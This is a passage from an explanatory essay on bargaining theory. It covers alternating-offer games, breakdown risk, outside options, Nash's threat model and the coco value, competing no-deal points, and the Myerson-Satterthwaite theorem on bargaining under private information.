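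Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that no other subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. Let m be the least that Bill can get in any such equilibrium when he makes the first offer. If Jack makes the first offer instead, he has to leave Bill at least 0.9m, because Bill could refuse and get at least m a period later. So Jack can get at most 1 − 0.9m when he proposes, which is worth at most 0.8 × (1 − 0.9m) to him one period earlier. When Bill proposes, he can therefore keep at least the rest, 0.2 + 0.72m. So m is at least 0.2 + 0.72m, which means that it is at least 0.2/0.28, the share we found above. The same reasoning with "most" and "least" exchanged shows that Bill cannot get more.

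A player gets a larger share in this game by being more patient. If Bill's discount factor rose from 0.9 to 0.99, his share would rise from 71 to 96 cents. Going first also helps. If Jack made the first offer, Bill would get 64 cents instead of 71. But this advantage shrinks as offers come faster. With ten offers in the time that one used to take, Bill would get 68.3 cents if he went first and 67.6 if Jack did. As the time between offers approaches zero, Bill's share approaches 67.9 cents whoever goes first.

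In this limit, the shares depend only on relative impatience. Each man's discount rate is the negative natural logarithm of his discount factor, so Bill's rate is about 0.105 and Jack's is about 0.223. Bill's share is Jack's rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If both men had the same rate, they would split the dollar equally.

Usher objects that the formula is exact only if the players live forever and the pie never shrinks. By the formula, two people with discount rates of 9 and 1 percent a year would get 10 and 90 percent of the pie. But if somebody were to impose an equal split after eight years, the more impatient person could get about 37 percent at the start. Usher adds that opportunities in business and politics rarely last five years, so how fast the pie shrinks may affect the deal more than the discount rates do.

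### Impatience and the fear of breakdown

Two people who do not mind waiting may still want to settle quickly, because something might end the talks. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared this motive with impatience in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. They found that each motive leads to a Nash solution when it is weak, but the two solutions may differ.

Suppose Bill and Jack take turns making offers about their nine goods, and each refusal carries a 10 percent risk that the talks will end with no deal. In equilibrium, Bill proposes a deal worth (12.61, 4.70) to Bill and Jack, in which Jack has a 70 percent chance of getting the ball. Jack would have proposed (11.35, 5.22). He accepts Bill's offer because refusing would give him a 90 percent chance of 5.22, which is also worth 4.70. If the risk is only 1 percent, Bill proposes (12.06, 4.97). As the risk approaches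 zero, the deal approaches Nash's swap, worth (12, 5).

This is because the two proposals always have the same product of gains. In this example, Jack's proposal gives Bill 90 percent of what Bill's own proposal gives him, and vice versa, so both products are equal, at about 59.2. The deal with the largest product lies between the two proposals on the frontier, and they converge on it as the risk falls.

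If impatience is the motive instead, a similar argument leads to the weighted Nash product, which raises each agent's gain to the power of 1 divided by that agent's discount rate. If Jack's rate is twice Bill's, and the tabulated gains lose a fixed percentage of their value with each period of delay, they choose the deal that maximises the square of Bill's gain times Jack's gain. This is the swap worth (14, 4), in which Bill keeps the ball. Bill's greater bargaining power comes entirely from his patience, since both men are already bargaining as well as possible.

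The two motives also call for different measures of utility. When agents fear a breakdown, refusing an offer is a gamble, so utility has to represent their attitudes to gambles, as it does in Nash's theory. When they are impatient, utility has to represent their willingness to wait for a larger share. Binmore and colleagues note that we can then represent the same preferences in more than one way. In the example of the dollar, we could change Jack's discount factor from 0.8 to 0.9, the same as Bill's, if we also set Jack's utility equal to his share raised to the power of 0.47. The ordinary Nash product, with equal exponents, then gives Bill the same 68 cents.

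The no-deal point also depends on whether the danger is breakdown or delay. It is what the agents would get after the talks collapsed in the first case, and what they would get if they argued forever in the second. If a strike ended in a final breakdown, for example, the workers would find other jobs and the firm would find other workers. While the strike lasts, the workers have only strike pay and the firm loses its sales. When both dangers are present, the no-deal point lies between these outcomes, and it is closer to the breakdown outcome when a breakdown is likely and the agents are patient.

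### Risk aversion

The fear of a breakdown puts cautious people at a disadvantage. Suppose Bill and Jack are dividing a dollar and have the utilities from Tatur's example. Bill's utility is his share, x, and Jack's is the square root of his share, 1 − x. Jack is risk-averse, meaning he prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. For example, he is indifferent between 25 cents for certain and an even chance of the whole dollar.

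The Nash solution maximises x times the square root of 1 − x. The same x maximises the square of that product, x² × (1 − x), which is largest when x is two thirds, so Jack gets only a third of the dollar.

To see why, suppose they are about to split the dollar equally and each considers holding out for one more cent. Bill would accept up to about a 2 percent risk of breakdown to get it. Jack would accept only about 1 percent, because the extra cent is worth less to him relative to the 50 cents he could lose. When Bill has 67 cents and Jack has 33, both would accept a risk of about 1.5 percent, so neither has a stronger reason than the other to hold out.

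The economist Frederik Zeuthen used this comparison in 1930 to predict who would give way in a dispute. Suppose Bill insists on the swap worth (14, 4) and Jack on the one worth (12, 5). If Bill gives way, he gets 12 instead of 14, so he should hold out only if the risk of breakdown is below one seventh, or about 14 percent. If Jack gives way, he gets 4 instead of 5, so he can tolerate a risk of up to 20 percent. Zeuthen's principle is that the agent who can tolerate less risk concedes, so Bill gives way. The surviving proposal always has the larger product of gains. Binmore considers the principle obsolete because the game of alternating offers leads to the same solution without a special assumption about who concedes.

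In Rasmusen's game of toughness, too, the more risk-averse player gets a smaller share, but this depends on a risk that the talks will break down. If Bill and Jack knew that the talks could never break down, and wanted to settle only because they disliked waiting, their attitudes to risk would not affect how they divided the dollar.

### Outside options

An agent may have an alternative to the deal. Suppose Bill could get 30 cents elsewhere while Jack could get nothing, and each cares only about how much money he gets. How much the alternative helps Bill depends on whether he might end up with it because the talks collapse, or could get it only by choosing to leave.

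If every refusal carries a small risk that talks will collapse and leave both men with their outside payoffs, the no-deal point is (0.3, 0). An agreement is then worth 70 cents more than a collapse. They split the 70 cents equally, so Bill gets 30 cents plus 35, or 65 cents. A better outside payoff always helps him, because it makes refusing an offer less risky.

Now suppose that the talks can break down only if Bill walks away. If the two men are equally patient and offers follow each other quickly, Bill can get 50 cents by staying. He would do worse by leaving for 30, so Jack can ignore any threat to do so, and Bill gets 50 cents, just as he would without the option. If the option were worth 60 cents, Bill would leave rather than accept 50, so Jack would have to offer him 60, but no more than that.

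| Bill can get elsewhere | Bill's share if the talks may collapse | Bill's share if he can choose to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Economists call the outcomes in the middle column "split the difference" and those in the last column "deal me out". The last column usually applies to an employee with a job offer from another firm, since nobody forces the employee to take it. An offer that the employee would turn down anyway should then make no difference to the wage. Binmore complains that labour economists traditionally treat the outside job as the no-deal point, although a strike does not usually force workers to take another job.

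In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two predictions on people bargaining in a laboratory. The prediction that an outside option matters only if the bargainer would otherwise use it did well compared with the conventional prediction, which treats the option as the no-deal point.

The deal-me-out result depends on when an agent can leave. In the game above, Bill can leave only after refusing an offer from Jack, so Jack always has a chance to keep him. Shaked also studied a game in which a player can leave as soon as the other refuses, as a trader might by hanging up the telephone. A player can then present an offer as final. The other player believes this in some equilibria but not in others, so the game no longer has a single outcome.

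### Procedures designed to reach a particular deal

Economists can also start from a deal and look for a procedure that leads to it, as Hervé Moulin did in 1984 for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In his game, the agents first bid probabilities for the right to make the opening proposal, and the higher bid wins. If the loser rejects the proposal and makes a counterproposal that the winner accepts, a lottery is held in which the counterproposal takes effect with the probability that the winner bid, and otherwise there is no deal.

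Echenique and Núñez's "multimatum", in which Caesar offers a set of policies and Bibulus may answer with another set, is also of this kind. They designed it to reach the compromise they propose. Bibulus's set must be at least as large as Caesar's. Otherwise Bibulus could answer with only his favourite policy, and Caesar would have to take it.

In the earlier example of choosing a number between 0 and 1, suppose Caesar would like 0.1 and Bibulus would like 0.5. To reach the compromise of 0.375, Caesar offers all the numbers that Bibulus likes no better than 0.375. Since Bibulus minds a move to the left twice as much as a move to the right, these are the numbers from 0 to 0.375 and from 0.75 to 1, which make up 62.5 percent of the range.

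Bibulus can pick 0.375 from this set. If he refuses, his own set must also cover at least 62.5 percent of the range. Any set that large contains a number that Caesar likes at least as much as 0.375, and Caesar will choose it. All such numbers are 0.375 or lower, so Bibulus cannot gain by refusing.

If Caesar is greedier, he does worse. Suppose he aims for 0.3 by offering only the numbers from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.9 to 1. These cover 40 percent of the range, so Bibulus can refuse and offer everything from 0.5 to 1. Caesar's best choice from that set is 0.5, which is what Bibulus wants. The more of the range Caesar offers, the less Bibulus can gain by refusing.

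Echenique and Núñez prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game leads to a compromise, as long as neither agent is at a peak of its preferences there. They suggest the procedure resembles some real political bargaining, such as negotiations between two chambers of a legislature, where the rules limit the number of rounds.

### Do these models explain the deal or assume it?

Usher argues that such games do not explain bargaining. If the outcome follows from the rules and the players' discount rates, bargaining is "playacting", because nothing is left to bargain about. In Rubinstein's game, the players may only make an offer, say yes or say no, and only at fixed times. Real negotiators interrupt each other, tell stories and appeal to fairness, and nobody makes them stay silent between offers. Usher also worries that the models make bargaining look more reliable than it is.

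An explanation can be correct even if the agents could have worked out the result in advance, so the complaint about playacting is not convincing. Jack accepts 29 cents in Rubinstein's game because he knows what refusing would lead to. His impatience lowers his share even though he never has to wait.

The objection that nobody enforces the rules is more serious. Binmore agrees that the outcome is indeterminate without a procedure, but argues that some procedures need less enforcement than others. An ultimatum works only if something prevents the other agent from making a counteroffer, and Moulin's game needs a referee. When offers alternate rapidly, an agent who refuses an offer can make a counteroffer almost at once, and it hardly matters who started, so neither agent has an obvious reason to break the rules.

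There is good reason to prefer Rubinstein's game to an ultimatum, but its result still depends on details that an observer may not know. Suppose Bill and Jack are dividing a dollar, and each period of delay costs each of them a fixed sum instead of a fraction of the dollar. Rubinstein proved that if delay costs Bill 1 cent and Jack 2, and Bill makes the first offer, Bill gets the whole dollar. If delay instead costs Bill 2 cents and Jack 1, Bill gets only 1 cent. If their costs are equal, the game has many equilibria, and in some of them the players agree only after a delay.

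Even with ordinary discounting, the game has many equilibria if the players can divide the dollar only into whole cents and share a discount factor above 0.99. A period's delay then costs a player less than a cent, so holding out for another cent can be worthwhile, and any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues reply that people usually notice small sums of money more readily than such small losses from delay. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) shows that there can also be several equilibria when the players' payoffs during a disagreement depend on what they do in the meantime, as when a union can choose whether to strike.

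Binding commitments can also change the deal, or prevent one. In Usher's example, the person with a discount rate of 9 percent gets only a tenth of the pie in Rubinstein's game. This person could sign a contract with a third party, promising to pay a large sum if they ever accept less than 60 percent. The other person would then have to give way or get nothing. But if both sign such contracts, they may end up with no deal. Binmore answers most threats by pointing out that announcing a commitment is not the same as making one, but here the contract makes the threat credible. Binmore and colleagues accept that commitments are overwhelmingly important wherever people can really make them.

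The agents could try to agree on a procedure first, but that would be as hard as agreeing on a deal, because each of them values a procedure for the deal it leads to. Bill and Jack, for example, would each want to be the one who makes the ultimatum. A third party could impose a procedure, as the Roman senate might have imposed the multimatum on Caesar and Bibulus. But the senate would first have to decide how to measure the size of a set of policies, and that choice largely determines which compromise the two would reach.

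## How do the no-deal outcome and threats change the deal?

If Bill and Jack fail to agree, they keep their own goods. Now suppose Bill would also ruin Jack's hat, which is worth 2 to Jack, and would lose nothing by doing so. The no-deal point moves from (0, 0) to (0, −2). The frontier stays the same, because nobody gains from a ruined hat. But most bargaining solutions measure gains from the no-deal point, so they now give deals that are better for Bill, even though he never has to carry out the threat.

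| Rule | No-deal point (0, 0) | No-deal point (0, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (12, 5) | (13, 4.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (11.17, 5.28) | (12.68, 4.66) |
| Egalitarian | (6.75, 6.75) | (8.25, 6.25) |

Only rules that ignore the no-deal point, such as the utilitarian rule, give the same answer as before.

Carrying out a threat often hurts the person who made it too. If ruining the hat would make Bill worse off by 1, the Nash solution would be (12.5, 4.75). If it would make him worse off by 2, the solution would return to (12, 5).

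Harsanyi and Selten distinguished bargaining with fixed threats from bargaining with variable threats (quoted in Kalai and Kalai, 2011, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*). Threats are fixed when the situation determines what happens without a deal, and variable when each agent can choose how it will retaliate and commit itself to doing so. A union that can decide whether to strike has a variable threat. Unlike a job offer from another firm, a variable threat can strengthen an agent's bargaining position just by making the other agent worse off.

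### Nash's model of threats

Nash extended his theory to variable threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his model, each agent first commits to a policy that it will carry out if the talks fail. The two policies together determine the no-deal point, and the agents then make the deal that the Nash solution picks for that point. Both agents foresee this, so each chooses its threat for its effect on the deal, not for the payoff from carrying it out.

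The model is simplest when the agents can pay each other and care only about money. They then choose the policies that earn the most in total and split the surplus over the no-deal point equally.

Suppose a rancher and a farmer each earn $5 when they act separately and could not earn more than $10 in total whatever they did, so they have no gains to share. But the rancher could drive the herd through the farmer's crops. This would cost the rancher $2 and the farmer $10, leaving the rancher with $3 and the farmer with a loss of $5.

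If the rancher names this as the threat, the total at the no-deal point is −2. The largest total is 10, so a deal is now worth 12 more than no deal, and each gets half of that gain. The rancher gets 3 + 6 = 9 and the farmer gets −5 + 6 = 1. The farmer pays the rancher $4 and the cattle stay out of the crops. The deal is efficient and the rancher never carries out the threat, but the farmer is $4 worse off than if the two had been unable to bargain.

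In general, let s be the largest total and (d1, d2) the no-deal point. The first agent then gets

d1 + (s − d1 − d2)/2 = s/2 + (d1 − d2)/2,

and the second gets s/2 − (d1 − d2)/2. So the threats matter only through the difference between the two no-deal payoffs. Each extra dollar of harm to the farmer brings the rancher 50 cents, and each extra dollar that the harm would cost the rancher takes 50 cents away. A threat is worth making if it would hurt the other agent more than the one who makes it.

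When both agents have threats to choose from, the first tries to make the difference as large as possible and the second tries to make it as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem there is a definite difference that each side can hold the other to. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give this example:

| | Second agent plays left | Second agent plays right |
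|---|---|---|
| First agent plays up | (1, 5) | (2, 4) |
| First agent plays down | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If they act separately, the first agent plays up and the second plays left, giving payoffs of (1, 5). But the first agent can threaten to play down, which changes the difference between its payoff and the second agent's from −4 to 0. The largest total payoff is 6, so each agent gets 3, and the second agent compensates the first for cooperating.

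Suppose that playing down against left gave payoffs of (−1, 0), so that the first agent would lose 1. The best difference the first agent can guarantee is now −1, and the deal becomes (2.5, 3.5). Lloyd Shapley's older measure of the agents' positions gives (3.5, 2.5) in both versions. It counts both the 1 that the first agent can secure by playing up and its power to hold the second agent to 0 by playing down, although the first agent can't do both at once. Kohlberg and Neyman prefer Nash's approach because it accounts for how much a threat would hurt the agent making it.

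Nash also derived the result from axioms by adding two to his earlier list, which Treutlein sets out. The first is that an agent cannot gain from having fewer threats to choose from. The second is that, for each agent, there is some way to restrict each side to a single threat without making that agent better off.

Suppose we restrict the first agent to its best threat. By the first axiom, this cannot help it. By the second, we can then restrict the other agent to some single threat without helping the first. These two threats fix the no-deal point, so the ordinary Nash solution applies, and it gives the first agent at least what its best threat guarantees against any reply. Neither restriction helped the first agent, so it must get at least this much without them. The same is true of the other agent. Since the two guaranteed amounts form an efficient deal, neither agent can get more.

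### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai reach the same deal by splitting a game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. They call the result the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive value". Each agent gets half of the largest total payoff, plus or minus the value of the competitive part.

For the rancher and the farmer, half of the largest total payoff is 5. In the competitive part, the rancher gets half the difference between their payoffs, which is 0 if the cattle stay out of the crops and 4 if the cattle trample them. So the coco value is 5 + 4 = 9 for the rancher and 5 − 4 = 1 for the farmer.

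A no-deal point can also favour one side even when nobody wants to do harm. In one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, two hot-dog vendors each choose between the airport and the beach, and split the customers if they choose the same place. The second vendor makes twice as much per hot dog.

| | Second vendor at airport | Second vendor at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at airport | (20, 40) | (40, 200) |
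| First vendor at beach | (100, 80) | (50, 100) |

Acting separately, both vendors go to the beach, where the first earns $50 and the second earns $100. Going to the beach is also each vendor's best threat. Together they can earn at most $240, which is $90 more. The coco value splits that $90 equally, giving the first vendor $95 and the second $145. To reach this split, the first vendor goes to the airport and the second pays the first $55.

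Information can improve a vendor's position too. Suppose the beach has 200 customers on sunny days and none on cloudy days, instead of 100 every day, and only the first vendor knows the forecast. The coco value is then (115, 145), so knowing the forecast is worth $20 to the first vendor, and the second loses nothing.

Kalai and Kalai offer the coco value mainly as advice to an arbitrator, not as a description of how people bargain. It requires binding agreements and side payments, and it assumes that both agents value money in proportion to the amount. They show that the solutions Nash, Selten and Howard Raiffa reached separately coincide under these conditions.

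They also prove that, for games without private information, only the coco value satisfies five axioms:

- The payoffs add up to the largest total.
- A fixed gift of money to one player raises that player's value by the same amount.
- If one player earns more than the other in every outcome, that player's value is at least as high.
- Adding an action that only duplicates a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
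- An extra action never lowers a player's value.

The last axiom forces the farmer to pay. Suppose first that the rancher cannot keep the cattle out of the crops, and that the farmer can put up a fence that would leave them with (9, 1). The rancher ends up $8 ahead of the farmer with or without the fence, so the second and third axioms require a value at which the rancher is at least $8 ahead. The total is 10, so the rancher gets at least 9. Giving the rancher the extra option of controlling the cattle can't lower the rancher's value. If the fence is then removed, the farmer cannot gain from losing that option, and the total is still 10, so the rancher still gets at least 9.

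### Which no-deal point is right?

The same problem arises without money. Treutlein gives an example that amounts to a prisoner's dilemma in which the second agent has an additional, harmful option.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects | Second agent does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| First agent defects | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

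If the two agents act separately, both defect and get (3, 3). With this as the no-deal point, the Nash solution is (4, 4). But the second agent does better by threatening harm, which moves the no-deal point to (−3, 2) and the Nash solution to (2.5, 4.75). The first agent then gets less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining.

One objection to the threat point is that it rewards people for finding new ways to hurt each other. Diffractor (2022), a pseudonymous forum writer, points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that if you acquire an option that is worth nothing to you but that someone else would pay $1,000 to avoid, the coco value awards you $500. You would therefore be willing to spend up to $500 to acquire the option. The final deal would still be efficient given everybody's options, but the money spent preparing the threat would be wasted.

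*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* defends the last axiom by arguing that an arbitrator should reward players for revealing their options, or at least not punish them, because more options can mean a larger total. Diffractor replies that the axiom should be dropped. The farmer might well pay a rancher who could not stop the cattle, but it does not follow that the farmer should pay a rancher who could stop them.

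Diffractor proposes that the no-deal point be an equilibrium, in which each agent's fallback is its best response to the other's, and that the agents split the surplus equally from there. The rancher's best action without a deal is to leave the crops alone, so the no-deal point is (5, 5) and the farmer pays nothing. Specifically, the proposal uses a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random device such as a coin recommends an action to each agent and neither agent gains by ignoring its recommendation.

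The game of chicken shows two drawbacks of this proposal. Suppose two drivers head towards each other. They get 3 each if both swerve and 0 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If the first car has no steering wheel, the second driver's best response is to swerve, so the fallback is (5, 1). Its total of 6 is the largest possible, so there is no surplus to split. If the first driver gains the ability to swerve, (1, 5) is also an equilibrium, as is a coin toss between the two, which gives each driver 3 on average. So an extra option can make the first driver worse off, and the proposal does not determine which equilibrium to use. The coco value is (3, 3) with or without the steering wheel, because the second driver can threaten to crash.

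When the fallback is an equilibrium, a tiny change in payoffs can also shift the deal a lot. Suppose driving the herd through the crops is a shortcut that saves the rancher a cent. Trampling is then the rancher's best action without a deal, so the no-deal point becomes (5.01, −5). An equal split of the surplus now gives the rancher about $10 and the farmer about nothing, so a one-cent change in the rancher's costs has moved about $5 from the farmer to the rancher.

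Treutlein suggests another proposal for further study, the ROSE value, which avoids this jump. Suppose two agents can pay each other and one moves first. The first mover chooses an action, then pays the other just enough to choose the response that makes their total as large as that action allows. The first mover's share is the most it can get this way, and the other's share is the rest of the largest total possible under any actions. Each agent's ROSE value is the average of its share when it moves first and its share when it moves second.

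Trampling the crops doesn't help the rancher here, because it lowers the total by more than it lowers what the farmer could get alone. The result is (5, 5), and if the shortcut saved the rancher a cent, the farmer would pay only a cent to keep the crops.

But the ROSE value limits the reward for favours as well as for threats. In a game from Kalai and Kalai, one player can give up $1 so that the other gains $3. The coco value leaves each player $1 ahead, so the first player receives $2 for the sacrifice. Under the ROSE value, the first player receives only $1, which just covers the cost, and the other keeps the whole net gain. The ROSE value also violates the axiom that extra options never hurt. Any rule that satisfies the other four axioms but differs from the coco value must violate it.

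A commenter on Diffractor's post suggests using whatever really happens when talks fail as the no-deal outcome, which would help ensure that both agents prefer the deal to walking away. If agents always agree, nobody finds out what that outcome would have been, so the commenter suggests assuming that talks sometimes fail and looking at the results. The commenter also notes that using an equilibrium as the no-deal outcome gives agents a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. For instance, the rancher might hire a foreman who enjoys trampling crops and let the foreman decide what to do if talks fail.

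### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Once the farmer has refused to pay, the rancher would lose $2 by trampling the crops. Daniel Ellsberg discussed this problem in a 1959 lecture, published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener or is irrational, so threats are implausible at first, and the threatener has to make them plausible enough to work.

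How plausible the threat must be depends on the stakes. If the farmer refuses to pay and the rancher carries out the threat with probability p, the farmer's expected payoff is 5 − 10p. Paying leaves the farmer with 1, so the farmer should pay only if p is above 40 percent.

An announcement alone may not achieve this, even if it is sincere. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have bluffed, and have also made threats they meant and then changed their minds.

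Nash's model avoids the problem by assuming that the agents must carry out their threats. Kohlberg and Neyman explain that without this assumption, standard equilibrium analysis treats a threat such as playing down as not credible, so it has no effect on the outcome. They still think the threat would matter in a cooperative process. Treutlein is more doubtful and suggests that the threat point may be the wrong one to use for people who cannot credibly commit.

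Repeated dealings can make threats credible without commitment. *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model* (Houba and Wen, 2007) generalises Busch and Wen's model, in which the agents commit to nothing in advance and choose how to treat each other after every refusal. An agent will carry out a threat today, even though doing so hurts it too, if backing down would lead to worse terms later. For example, the rancher might trample the crops this year because both expect that after backing down once, the rancher would never be paid again. But they could equally well expect the rancher never to trample anything, and then the farmer would pay nothing.

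Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, study agents who interact repeatedly and can sign contracts. They develop a suggestion by Nash for narrowing down the possible equilibria, and find that it supports his solution with threats. They also argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this setting than in Nash's original model, where the agents meet only once.

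### Refusing to give in

The farmer could adopt a policy of never paying anyone who threatens harm. The rancher gains from a threat only if the farmer pays, so a rancher who knew about this policy would leave the crops alone, and both would keep their $5. Diffractor similarly argues that a fallback is suspicious if someone chose it only because the other side would give in to it, since the threatener would want a different fallback if talks sometimes failed. Treutlein also finds it reasonable that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion and should not measure their gains from a fallback that the other side created by threatening them.

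But refusing leaves the farmer worse off when it fails to deter the threat. If the rancher really is committed, a farmer who refuses gets −5 instead of 1. The rancher gets 5 without making a threat, 9 from a threat if the farmer pays, and 3 if the farmer refuses. A rancher who cannot tell in advance which farmers will refuse therefore gains by threatening as long as more than a third of them pay. One farmer's refusal barely changes that proportion, and it protects other farmers more than the one who refuses.

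The threatener can also reason in terms of policies. The commenter on Diffractor's post argues that agents can choose any policy, and that driving straight ahead if bargaining fails may be the best one, judged by its actual results. On this view, it isn't absurd to plan to carry out a threat that would hurt you, if having the plan means you never need to carry it out. The argument favors neither side, and if one agent commits to its threat while the other commits to refusing, they reach no deal.

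Someone who refuses all threats also needs to know what counts as one. Treutlein notes that the difference between extortion and a fair trade depends on what we take as the default. A baker who won't hand over a loaf without payment is offering a trade if the baker owns the loaf, but extorting the customer if the customer already owns it. The rancher's demand looks like extortion because we assume the crops should be safe. If the rancher had always used the shortcut and had a legal right to it, the same $4 might look like a fair price for giving it up.

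### Choosing a no-deal point without talks

Treutlein is mainly interested in agents who cannot communicate. They live in parts of the universe too far apart to affect each other, but each reasons that others who think similarly will probably make a similar choice. An agent that helps with the others' goals can then expect that they are helping with its own. These agents need a compromise, but they hold no talks that could fail, so it is unclear what "no deal" means for them.

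The equilibrium of separate action is a natural candidate for the no-deal outcome, because it is what the agents would do if their choices told them nothing about one another. Nobody here makes explicit threats, so coercion would seem to matter even less than in ordinary bargaining. But Treutlein applies bargaining theory to such agents partly because its solutions might be focal points, and the theory of threats could be relevant for the same reason. Treutlein proves that the Nash solution is consistent with this kind of reasoning whether we measure gains from the threat point or from the equilibrium of separate action, so we can't use consistency to choose between them.

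With three or more agents, the equilibrium of separate action has the further drawback that it doesn't account for deals among only some of them. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 5, 5 and 15 at this equilibrium. The first two can get 8 each by cooperating with each other, which leaves the third with at most 5. No feasible deal gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, so the third can't be sure of getting 15. Treutlein therefore suggests another no-deal point, at which each agent does the best it can for itself while the others make whatever efficient arrangement among themselves is worst for it. This point allows for deals that exclude an agent, but not for actions meant only to hurt it. With two agents, it is the same as the equilibrium of separate action.

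## Why do negotiators sometimes miss every efficient deal?

Bill and Jack can keep improving their deal until it is efficient, because each knows what the other values, both remain free to change the deal, and neither turns down an improvement. Bargaining can fail to reach an efficient deal when any of these assumptions is false.

### Private information

The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. Each knows what the piano is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and the two values are independent. Under an efficient procedure, Peter would buy the piano whenever it is worth more to him than to Erika.

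If Erika can make one final offer, she asks for more than the piano is worth to her. For example, if it is worth 0.4 to her, her best price is 0.7, which gives her a 30 percent chance of earning 0.3. She would sell more often at 0.5 but earn only 0.1. So she fails to sell whenever the piano is worth between 0.4 and 0.7 to Peter, although both could have gained from a sale.

Alternatively, both could name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if Peter's price is at least as high as Erika's. Economists call this a double auction. If both named their true values, every worthwhile sale would go ahead. But Erika gains by asking for slightly more than her true value. She loses only the sales in which Peter's bid is barely above that value, which would have earned her almost nothing, and she gets a better price in every other sale. Peter has the same reason to bid less than the piano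 is worth to him.

In one equilibrium, Erika asks for two thirds of her value plus 1/4, and Peter bids two thirds of his value plus 1/12. If the piano is worth 0.4 to her and 0.6 to him, she asks for about 0.52 and he bids about 0.48, so they don't trade. They trade only if the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to Peter than to Erika.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

No change to the rules can solve this problem completely, as Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). Their theorem concerns a seller with one indivisible object and a possible buyer, who both care only about their average gain in money. The seller's value can lie anywhere in one interval and the buyer's anywhere in another, with a positive probability density throughout. The two values are independent, and each trader knows only their own. If the intervals overlap, no bargaining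 procedure has an equilibrium that meets all of these conditions:

- The buyer gets the object whenever it is worth more to the buyer, and the seller keeps it whenever it is worth more to the seller.
- Neither trader, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else contributes money.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, including those with many rounds of offers, because of a result called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask both traders for their values in confidence, work out what traders with those values would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the result. If Peter could gain by lying to the mediator, he could also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure, so the traders' original behavior would not have been an equilibrium. The proof therefore only has to consider mediators to whom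 both traders have good reason to be honest.

The proof calculates how much a negotiator must expect to gain to report his value honestly. Suppose the piano is worth 0.6 to Peter. Under an efficient procedure, a buyer who reports 0.59 gets the piano with probability 0.59, because that is the chance that it is worth less to Erika. If Peter reported 0.59, he would get the same terms as a buyer whose value really was 0.59, but the piano would be worth 0.01 more to him whenever he got it. To keep him honest, the mediator therefore has to give him an expected gain at least 0.59 × 0.01 higher than that buyer's.

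Adding up these steps from 0 to 0.6 gives an expected gain of 0.6²/2, or 0.18. Averaged over all of Peter's possible values, the expected gain is 1/6. Erika also needs an average of 1/6, so their gains must total 1/3 on average for both to be honest. But efficient trade produces an average gain of only 1/6, because the piano is sold half the time and the average gain per sale is 1/3. Somebody else would have to contribute the missing 1/6.

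A simple procedure makes honesty the best choice for both Peter and Erika. If there is a sale, Peter pays the value Erika reported and Erika receives the value Peter reported, so neither can improve their own price by lying. Each of them then receives the whole gain from the trade. The trade produces that gain only once, so the mediator has to pay an equal amount to make up the difference.

The shortfall depends on the probabilities, but it is positive whenever the intervals overlap. It equals the probability that the seller's value is below a given price times the probability that the buyer's is above it, integrated over all prices in the overlap. For the piano, this is the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is again 1/6.

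### How much do the traders lose?

Under the best possible procedure, Erika sells Peter the piano only when it is worth at least 1/4 more to him than to her. A positive difference of d between their values has a probability density of 1 − d, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1. This is 9/64, or about 0.141, compared with 0.167 under efficient trade. They miss 44 percent of the worthwhile sales but only 16 percent of the total gain, because the sales they miss are the least valuable.

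The equilibrium of the double auction described above achieves this maximum. But the auction has other equilibria, and in some of them the traders hardly ever trade.

The loss can be larger in other cases. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best procedure always secures at least half of the gains from efficient trade if the two values are independent. No higher share can be guaranteed, because in some cases the best procedure secures barely more than half. Earlier work had shown only that the guaranteed share was between 32 and 74 percent.

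To get this much, the procedure's designer has to know how likely each value is, and the traders have to predict each other's behaviour correctly. A procedure would be safer if honesty were each trader's best choice whatever the other did. If the seller must also receive everything the buyer pays, the only such procedures fix a price in advance, or draw one at random, and let each trader accept or refuse. A price of 0.5 for the piano gives an average gain of 1/8, not much less than 9/64. In other cases, even the best fixed price achieves only a tiny fraction of the possible gains.

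*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) studies procedures that destroy part of the buyer's payment. If they also use lotteries, these procedures can make both traders many times better off than any fixed price can. But they cannot guarantee any constant share of the possible gains either.

### Efficiency when values are private

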